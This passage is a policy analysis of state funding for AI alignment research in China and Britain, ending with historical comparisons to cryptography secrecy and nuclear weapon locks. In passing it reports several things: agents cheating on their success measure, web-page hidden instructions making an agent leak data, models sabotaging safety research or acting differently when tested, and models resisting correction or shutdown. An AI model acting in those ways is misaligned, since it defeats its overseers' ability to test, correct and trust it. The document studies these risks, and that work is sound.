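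State laboratories run larger projects, and less is publicly known about their cost. The best known is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose head also leads a national standards group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its researchers have turned the official formula into a diagram, with a system's capability on one axis and its safety on the other. They argue that development should follow the 45-degree line, so that neither gets far ahead of the other. In 2025 the laboratory released SafeWork-R1, a model trained to reason about safety. In the laboratory's own tests, SafeWork-R1 scored about 47% higher on average on safety benchmarks than the Alibaba model it was built from, with no loss of general ability.

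If that result holds up, it is a negative or zero alignment tax of the kind AE Studio hopes for. Measuring safety remains a problem, since *Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks partly measure general ability. There is also no public figure for how much of the laboratory's money goes to safety.

China has had an official counterpart to the British and American safety institutes since February 2025. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which puts development first for a domestic audience. "Network" is the more accurate term, because the association links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory instead of employing a large staff of its own. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says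 the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning their ambition into influence. One obstacle is presumably money, as the association has announced no research budget.

Companies pay for some of the work themselves. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their measure of success. DeepSeek has an ordinary commercial reason to develop such methods.

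### What the $8.2 billion fund is for

Some Americans believe that China spends far more than this. In June 2025 Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Beijing had established an $8.2 billion fund for research on centralised AI control. Other writers have repeated the figure to argue that the United States is losing a race to make AI controllable.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund began in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan. One of its two backers is the latest of the state funds that invest in Chinese chipmakers. Its registered business is private equity investment, investment management and asset management, and doesn't include control research or any other safety research.

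The confusion may come from another ambiguous word, *kekong* (可控), which means "controllable". Xi used it in two ways at the Politburo session. When discussing risk, he wanted AI itself to be controllable, and when discussing chips, he wanted China to build an "autonomously controllable" system of hardware and software. "Autonomously controllable" is a standard phrase for technology that foreigners can't cut off. A fund for controllable AI in this second sense would buy chip factories, but an American reading the phrase in translation could easily think it meant alignment.

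The fund may still invest in some companies that make AI more dependable, since dependable products sell. But those investments would support near-term reliability, and the fund's managers would expect a return. The fund's capital is about 20,000 times one of the science foundation's larger grants. This isn't the ratio of growth to safety in Chinese spending, because it compares a pool of investments with a single project, but it does show that an estimate of safety research could be far too high if it included the fund.

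The error weakens one argument for American spending but doesn't show that the spending is a bad idea. If superhuman alignment is a best-shot good, China's neglect of it would give another country more reason to fund it, since nobody else would be about to solve the problem.

### How much Chinese research concerns superhuman systems

Chinese researchers publish on frontier safety. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over six months, and attributed a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. The subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Robustness was a strength, but interpretability received little attention. The 2025 edition found that the monthly number of papers had more than doubled in a year.

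Some of this work is directly about supervising systems stronger than their supervisors. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) listed papers on "superalignment", another name for superhuman alignment, among its main items. *Aligner*, the small correcting model that Rosenblatt cites to argue for American subsidies, came from Peking University. Its developers also tested whether a weaker model's corrections could help to train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people training a system that surpasses them. An American company thus used openly available Chinese research to argue for a national advantage.

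Superhuman alignment is nevertheless likely to be a small part of the total, because official priorities lie elsewhere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. That reasoning is sensible for a regulator deciding what to inspect next year, but it is a poor guide to basic research, which has to start much earlier.

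Test results suggest a similar imbalance, although they cover models from several countries, not only China. Concordia, which runs the testing platform, headlined its May 2026 findings "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". Misuse safeguards are also easier to check than loss-of-control safety, since a regulator can ask a model for something dangerous and see whether it refuses.

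However, rankings can change quickly. The think tank's report came out in late 2025, before the Hugging Face attack. By September 2026, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as having prepared for some of the dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic. If such incidents continue, buyers will start to see loss of control as a present defect that they want fixed.

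### What Chinese military writers worry about

China's armed forces have much the same reasons as the Pentagon to want dependable AI. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the 2026–30 plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI is central, and emphasises unmanned and autonomous systems.

Chinese specialists have written fairly openly about the problems with military AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of their journal articles for a 2024 study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The specialists doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat, in part because commanders can't see how the systems reach their conclusions. They also complained of too little military data for training, vulnerable networks and weak testing methods. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its military has less recent combat data than the US military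 and fewer chances to discover system failures in combat.

These worries do not prove restraint. A researcher who writes that military AI lacks explainability may be seeking funding to work on the problem, as is normal in journals. The articles also give the views of officers and academics, and the people who decide what to buy may disagree. The Pentagon published principles on reliable AI years before Hegseth told his commanders to accept imperfect alignment.

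It is uncertain whether the worries lead to spending. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a later CSET study, examines which companies and universities won nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't give a total for reliability research. Sorting the contract notices by purpose would give only a rough lower limit, because classified contracts would be missing and a contract for a drone may include testing that its title doesn't mention.

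One reason to expect strong demand is that the Chinese army answers to the Party before the state, and its political officers exist to make sure that it obeys. A weapon that acts on objectives nobody intended is therefore a political problem as well as a military one. But fear of such weapons could instead lead the Party to fund tighter human control over each one, which is cheaper than finding out what its software has learned.

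### Does safety count for as much as growth?

People who study these policies disagree about what the formula does. An optimist can point out that it has survived changes of technology since 2014, and that each new AI document has included more under security than the last. Framework 3.0 directs officials to act promptly on risks to human survival and calls for research on shared rules against catastrophic risk. A Chinese scientist seeking funding to study models that resist shutdown can now quote an official text in the application. An American applicant would find the Pentagon's January strategy much less useful for this purpose.

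China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is much more sceptical. It argues that the Party's political goals remain central and constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Sceptics can also cite the framework and China's economic targets. The framework's sentence giving development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重) also makes promoting innovation the first priority (第一要务), although it then makes preventing risk the starting point and the aim. China's economic planners expect AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030, but there is no comparable figure for safety. A clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law, covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, created no new legal requirements.

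In the terms of the joint-product condition, political control is a private benefit to the Party. It makes the state willing to pay more for alignment, because a model that reliably follows instructions also reliably avoids forbidden subjects. But the extra money goes first to the research that most improves political control, and better political filters don't benefit other countries.

Events in March 2026 suggest that parts of the Chinese government have different priorities for AI agents, although both accounts assume that China has a single view. That month Premier Li Qiang used his annual report to call for faster adoption of agents. Within days the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw, a popular agent program, leak data, and that the program could misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State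 Security published a guide to using OpenClaw safely, nicknamed the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The ministry worried that the program could spread misinformation.

The third account, that practice depends on the agency, fits the evidence best. The formula doesn't specify how much growth officials should give up for a given reduction in risk, so each agency can stress the half that suits its job. The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, tests models for safety, but Ding's *ChinAI #351* describes a scheme in which companies are invited to register, which is closer to a quality mark than an inspection. A Chinese laboratory's choice of research will therefore depend more on which agency can fund it than on Beijing's wording.

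### The October 2026 export controls

Chinese safety research helps other countries only if it leaves China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires permission. Of these, 23 are in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government affairs.

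The rest of the draft is much looser. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

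For published safety research, the exemption is about as good as foreigners could hope for. Anyone abroad can keep using *Aligner* or building on a paper about robustness. Research on making military agents dependable would mostly stay in China, but armies seldom publish such work anyway.

New models differ from those already released because their weights (a model's parameters) are not yet public. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. That suggests officials intend to let releases continue, and Concordia's brief on the controls also concluded that they were not the end of open weights. The registration process also means that a company now deals with the ministry before it publishes. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026)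 presents the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

The loss would hinder foreign safety researchers, because those who study how models work internally mostly depend on public weights, and the strongest models with public weights are Chinese. A university team in Ohio may well be studying a model from Hangzhou, and the team's results help everyone who uses similar models, including the company that trained the one it studied.

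China has its own reasons to keep releasing model weights. Cheung and Wang report that open models offset a shortage of computing power, because developers elsewhere improve them for free, and that they give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. The government, banks and the army can run the models offline on secret data. A manager at the Chinese company Zhipu said Americans won't trust a Chinese company's online service, so they will use its models only if they can run them themselves. Foreign researchers benefit from these releases, although Chinese policy isn't designed for them.

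The arrangement may not last as the models improve. At a meeting China's highest court convened in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control: basic technology would need only a filing, frontier technology would need a security assessment and export controls, and technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. There is a serious safety case for such a ban, since nobody can recall published weights, and TC260 itself warns that users can strip the safeguards from an open model. The ban would make the most dangerous models harder to misuse, but it would leave outside researchers with only weaker ones to study.

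## Britain's public grants for alignment research

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Five months later the institute launched an international fund for alignment research. Britain is therefore a good test of whether a state that justifies its AI policy by national security will still pay for research on superhuman alignment.

### From safety to security

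The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would now concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

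Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the 2023 mandate, which covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses of their own.

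The institute did drop part of its mandate, as critics said, but it kept the part that matters most for superhuman alignment. The press release doesn't include loss of control among its examples, but ten days later a minister told Parliament that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The institute's later work is better evidence than either statement. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe the institute's tests of whether a model working as a research assistant in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. They admit that the tests could miss a model that did so only when it was confident of not being caught. In December 2026 the institute also reported that advanced models were becoming harder to monitor. An agency that had narrowed its interests to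 criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to do this work.

### The Alignment Project

The institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. Although small for a government, the sum was large for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

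Some of the money came from outside Britain. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government joined later. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth.

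UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, which are to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security", even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. Researchers call the first problem control and the second alignment, but the paper describes them in terms of security. The institute invited proposals from mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, and told them that today's methods are probably insufficient for future systems.

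UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries, with an average grant of about £450,000.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for choosing among proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and the team's ability to deliver. It doesn't list whether the research would happen without the grant, although UK AISI's *Grants* says that the institute's smaller Challenge Fund seeks research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The guidance also lets each partner score applications by its own criteria, which matters because some partners are AI companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says, however, that the company's money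 didn't influence the selection and only let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted.

The terms are fairly generous to researchers. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), they keep their intellectual property, and the project gets a free worldwide licence to use and sublicense it. Applicants can be of any nationality. Instead of a grant, for-profit companies may get venture capital in exchange for shares. The funders decide any restrictions on publication case by case, which is looser than AI Forge's expectation of an open-source licence. They could therefore withhold sensitive results, but also commercially valuable ones.

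At least some of the work is public. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on teaching models their intended principles partway through training, acknowledges money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Since both funders care about alignment, it is hard to say how much of the paper is due to the British fund.

### What kind of research did the fund buy?

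Eight of the funded projects have public descriptions detailed enough to classify. The institute described three of them. Brooks (2026) described the four Canadian projects in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen described the eighth in *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

In the table below, a project counts as superhuman alignment if it deals with systems whose behaviour people can't judge by inspecting it, because the work is too hard to check or the system may be deceiving them. A project counts as near-term reliability if people would recognise the failure when they saw it. Projects on how AI systems learn or respond to incentives in general could serve both purposes, so they have their own category.

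| Project | What it studies | Class |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, Montreal | an AI system that proposes hypotheses and a second that checks them, with few goals of its own | superhuman alignment |
| ELLIS Institute, Tübingen | models that notice a test and behave differently | superhuman alignment |
| Linglong Kong, Alberta | whether corrective training works on a model that resists or deceives | superhuman alignment |
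| Bei Jiang, Alberta | the frequency of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find | near-term reliability |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | guarantees about groups of AI agents working together | near-term reliability |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, Yale and MIT | rules, incentives and limits on memory as ways to shape AI behaviour | could serve both |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | a training method whose results are easier to predict | could serve both |
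| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | how models learn, using simulated physics data with known answers | could serve both |

Three of the eight projects are about superhuman alignment, or six if all the general projects count towards it. By a similar rule, one of AI Forge's first 15 challenges and two of the nine on its second list were about overseeing AI whose work humans can't check. A reader could reasonably move the Tübingen project to reliability, because models' awareness of being tested already undermines the tests that buyers rely on. Superhuman alignment would still have a larger share than on either American list.

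The comparison is limited because the British sample covers only eight of 60 projects, and funders tend to publicise their most striking grants. It also compares what AI Forge's sponsors asked for with what the British funders paid for. Even so, a government agency with "security" in its name helped fund a project that it described as groundwork for "aligning superintelligent systems".

The way the fund chose projects may explain part of the difference. Future users of the research, mostly military or intelligence agencies, helped write AI Forge's challenges. In Britain, alignment researchers wrote the agenda, and the advisory board consists mostly of academics. UK AISI also told applicants that it had no preference between immediate and longer-term results. Security agencies have more immediate problems to solve, so long-term research probably has a better chance of funding when others choose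 the projects.

### Safeguarded AI and mathematical guarantees

Britain's other large programme is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research modelled loosely on DARPA. The programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. Its founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), starts from a weakness of ordinary testing. Testers can try only a finite number of questions, so a model that passes them all may still fail on one they didn't ask.

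Dalrymple wanted a guarantee covering every situation in a defined range:

for every starting condition C in the set I, P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Here I is the set of conditions the system might plausibly meet, and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, I might include every level of demand up to that of a record winter evening, with any two power lines out of action. Engineers would build a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as harm. One of Dalrymple's examples sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that someone suffers harm they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing.

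An AI system then searches for a controller and a proof that it meets the limit. A small, simple program checks the proof. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, like the solution to a sudoku. People therefore don't have to trust or understand the AI that did the search, even if it is far more capable than they are. If the check succeeds, the controller can run the grid. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

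This makes the idea relevant to superhuman alignment, but the proof applies only to the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that ice can bring down three lines at once, the proof would still be valid, but the real grid could still black out. CLARA has the same problem with its school bus. Dalrymple's answer was that people would audit the model, with help from AI.

ARIA planned to demonstrate the method on electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks, with at least one demonstration in an area where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also wanted the profits to give rival powers a reason to keep to an agreement restricting AI. In a simplified model, they could agree to use superhuman AI only inside such guarantees if the restrictions lasted less than 15 years and AI used under them earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would. This takes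 the joint-product argument further than most of its supporters do, since the private benefit has a strategic role as well as paying for the research.

### How the programme changed direction

ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for training AI systems to do the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. The decision applied the principle of additionality, and public funders rarely stop a competition so close to the deadline on the grounds that companies would do the work.

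ARIA then cancelled the second round of industrial projects and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI without open access to it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous AI might stay off the open market. Projects already under way continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

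The new director, Nora Ammann, rewrote the plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she concludes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the time available, and moves the £18 million into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and formally verify software. The aim is now to make society harder to damage. By December, ARIA was inviting teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. ARIA may fund nobody in a given round. The programme ends in 2027.

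Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with proven security, which a water company could install and benefit from immediately. This counts as near-term reliability under the rule used for the grants. Some of the tools may still help with superhuman systems, because Ammann wants a small human team to be able to audit the work of many more AI agents. But the programme has moved towards results with an obvious buyer. Its directors attribute this to the speed of AI progress, and there is no sign in their account that the defence ministry asked for it.

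### The economic case

The government says alignment will benefit the country by making people trust AI and therefore use it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" when announcing the first grants. This is a good argument for reliability research. It is a weaker argument for theoretical work on supervising superintelligence, because a hospital buying software that reads scans is unlikely to wait for that work.

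Ministers also hope Britain can sell assurance, such as tests and audits of AI systems. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms in Britain did this work, employing more than 12,000 people and adding about £1 billion to the economy. It thought that contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18% a year.

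Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of the other firms' business, such as a consultancy's work checking AI, counts as AI assurance. The forecast also assumes that the industry overcomes the obstacles to its growth, so it is closer to a target than a prediction. Better tests from the Alignment Project could give these firms something to sell, but research on rare failures would help them much sooner than research on superhuman systems.

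### Who gains from British money?

One objection is that Britain is paying for research that benefits American companies. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money and can use whatever the other four fifths produce, as long as the researchers publish it. American companies could gain even more from ARIA's tools. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on them, and calls this a win-win because more capable models will make the tools more useful. This training may also help the companies build more powerful AI sooner.

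Britain, however, gets most of the benefit of safety research when foreign companies use it. If an American company uses a method from Alberta to stop its agents from hiding their mistakes, British users are safer too. The government loses a possible commercial advantage, but a method that only British companies used would provide very little safety.

Britain's share of that benefit is small. It produces about 3% of the world's economic output, and if it receives 3% of the benefit, a £27 million fund has to be worth £900 million to the world before Britain recovers its money. If partners pay half, £450 million is enough. If a catastrophe would cost £15 trillion, the research would have to cut its probability by 0.006 percentage points in the first case and 0.003 in the second. Either reduction seems achievable, but nobody could measure a change that small, so a finance ministry has to accept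 it without proof.

Supporters of the spending can reply that Britain keeps the influence, skills and early warning it produces. There is some evidence of influence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which the Australian government funded, builds on a series of papers by Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, about having AI systems argue with each other so that a weaker judge can supervise them. Britain's early investment in this idea has helped direct Australia's research money, but that doesn't show that Britain can influence what an American company releases.

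The other two benefits come mainly from the institute itself. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* mentions more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, which provide early warning. The grants contribute less directly. Britain funds five researchers to work full-time in Tübingen, so their skills stay in Germany, but the institute can use their methods to improve its own tests.

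A government interested only in the benefits that stay in Britain could therefore keep the institute and stop funding research abroad. In February 2026 UK AISI promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

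## Cryptography and nuclear locks: what secrecy did to earlier research

Researchers in Britain's Alignment Project keep their intellectual property and have begun to publish results, but the British state kept some earlier protective research secret. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ did not make the discovery public until 1997. The United States has also kept secret some of what it knew about codebreaking, nuclear locks and thousands of private inventions.

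### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to write in code needed a secret key that they shared. An army with thousands of radios had to send out thousands of keys by courier. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces GCHQ's solution to an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories during the Second World War. The researcher proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver knew what the noise was and could subtract it, so the caller didn't need a secret.

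James Ellis of GCHQ argued in 1970 that mathematics could do the same for digital messages. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods.

Williamson's method works even with small numbers. A bank and a customer openly agree on the numbers 11 and 2. The bank secretly picks 3 and sends 2^3 = 8. The customer secretly picks 4, divides 2^4 = 16 by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. The bank raises 5 to the power of its own secret, 3, which gives 125, and the remainder after dividing by 11 is 4. The customer raises 8 to the power of 4, which gives 4,096, and the remainder is again 4. Both now have 4 as a key, although neither sent it. An eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5 and could find the secrets by trying every possibility. With numbers hundreds of digits long, that search would have taken far too long using the methods known in the 1970s.

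Academics in the United States soon made the same discoveries. The GCHQ dates below are those of its internal reports, as listed in an O'Reilly textbook.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The RSA method | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

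GCHQ began publishing its papers in December 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Whitfield Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

The public therefore got the methods two to six years late. The delay probably did little harm, because hardly anyone outside governments and banks was sending valuable data between computers in the mid-1970s. The remaining two decades of secrecy mostly kept the inventors from getting credit, since everyone else already had the methods. Britain also missed a commercial opportunity, as the patents on RSA and the company that sold it were American.

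According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Martin Hellman also introduced digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. GCHQ's claim covers key exchange and RSA but not signatures, so the open researchers went further in this respect.

Secrecy about AI safety could do more harm than GCHQ's secrecy about public-key cryptography did. Diffie and Hellman wanted to solve the same problem for civilians and didn't need GCHQ's resources to do it. A method for aligning superhuman systems might require computing power and unreleased models that few outsiders have, so they could take much longer to rediscover it. A four-year delay would also matter far more if companies were already running such systems.

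GCHQ reads other people's messages, and better encryption makes that harder, so it had a reason to keep public-key encryption secret whether or not it used the method itself. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* describes GCHQ pressing the government, shortly before the 1997 election, to outlaw public-key encryption unless the state held everyone's private keys. When foreigners adopted the agency's protective research, their messages became harder for it to read. A defence ministry that develops robust drones is in a similar position if its rivals can copy them.

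### Differential cryptanalysis and the DES cipher

IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave the public protection without sharing the knowledge behind it. In the mid-1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used for decades. IBM's designers knew of an attack that academics later called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and records how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce reveal information about the key.

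Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack, called differential cryptanalysis, in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, but that even small changes to the cipher's substitution tables could make it much weaker. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, explained this resistance in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994). The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead in cryptography.

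DES users benefited from this research starting in 1977, 13 years before Biham and Shamir published the attack, but people who designed their own ciphers did not. Biham and Shamir used the attack to break several versions of FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT had published in 1987. The NSA may have seen weak foreign ciphers as an advantage.

Secrecy also damaged trust. Since IBM wouldn't say how it had chosen the tables, academics suspected for years that they contained a back door for the NSA. The tables had no back door, but the academics were right to be wary, because the NSA had also favoured a key of only 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

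A government could treat AI safety the same way, by letting companies sell a model with secret protections built in. Foreign customers would get a safer product, but foreign developers couldn't make their own models safer, and nobody outside could check whether the protections did anything else.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon's arming system. Soldiers without the code can steal the weapon or load it onto an aircraft, but they can't set off a nuclear explosion. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

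The United States developed these locks after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960. The members found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an armed American sentry to stop a pilot from leaving with one. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

Commanders want a nuclear weapon always to work when the president orders it and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. A lock helps with "never" but can interfere with "always". Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons and each lock has a one in 500 chance of jamming. The army can expect to lose the use of two weapons, which it can tolerate. But if the only copy of the codes is in a bunker that the enemy destroys, it loses the use of all 1,000.

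Some officers apparently cared much more about "always". Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the government installed a safety device and its operators quietly removed most of the benefit.

Military AI has the same dilemma, because it must always work when ordered to and never act without authorisation. Emil Michael's worry that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle was about the first requirement. The tests that Pistillo and Stix proposed, such as checking whether a model secretly uses forbidden tools, are mostly about the second.

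PALs are also a nearly pure example of a joint product, because they give the president firmer control of the arsenal and lower the risk of an unauthorised nuclear explosion for every country. The United States would have gained in the same way from locks on Soviet weapons, many of which were aimed at American cities.

### When the United States shared its locks

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases to examine why the United States helped some nuclear states with technology for securing their weapons and not others.

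| Country | Period | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1960s | passed on the basic idea of the locks |
| Russia | 1990s | worked with Russian laboratories on keeping warheads safe and secure |
| China | 1990s | turned down a request for help with PALs |
| Pakistan | after 2001 | supplied guards' equipment and training, but not PALs |

Ding attributes this pattern to the complexity of the technology and the ties between American scientists and those of the other country. Hostility alone can't explain it, since the Soviet Union of the 1960s was a far more dangerous enemy than Pakistan was in 2001. The early locks were simple enough that an American official could describe the idea in a speech, and Soviet engineers could design their own version without learning much about American warheads.

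By the 1990s the locks were part of the weapon's design. To share them, American experts would have had to work closely with foreign experts and pass on unwritten know-how, which might have revealed how the warheads worked. The United States was willing to do this kind of work with Russian scientists because joint projects had built trust between the two sides. It had no comparable relationship with Chinese or Pakistani scientists.

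Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was also poor, unusually friendly and had thousands of badly guarded warheads, so the United States had more to gain there. Recipients also have doubts. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) applies the precedent to AI. It accepts that the United States may want, for its own sake, to make its competitors' AI safer, but warns that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable. It suggests that cooperating on risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer.

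RAND's caution is sensible for methods like RLHF, which made models easier to control and much more useful. Other safety research is more like the early locks. A test for whether a model resists being shut down can help a foreign laboratory find a fault without showing it how to build a stronger model. If the United States applied RAND's caution to all technical work, it would also withhold tests like these, which it could share at little risk.

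RAND adds that later cooperation may depend on earlier contact between experts, which has become rarer. NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, reports that competition between the United States and China has derailed their official engagement on the subject. Experts from both countries still met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

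### What wartime secrecy orders did to American inventors

Economists have measured some of the harm done by secrecy by studying patents. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors who disobeyed could lose the patent, and the penalty later included up to two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the roughly 11,200 orders that followed, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. One government agency's recommendation was enough to make an invention secret, but three others had to agree before the order could be lifted early. Officials tended to be cautious, and most orders lasted until 30 November 1945, when the patent office cancelled nearly all of them at once.

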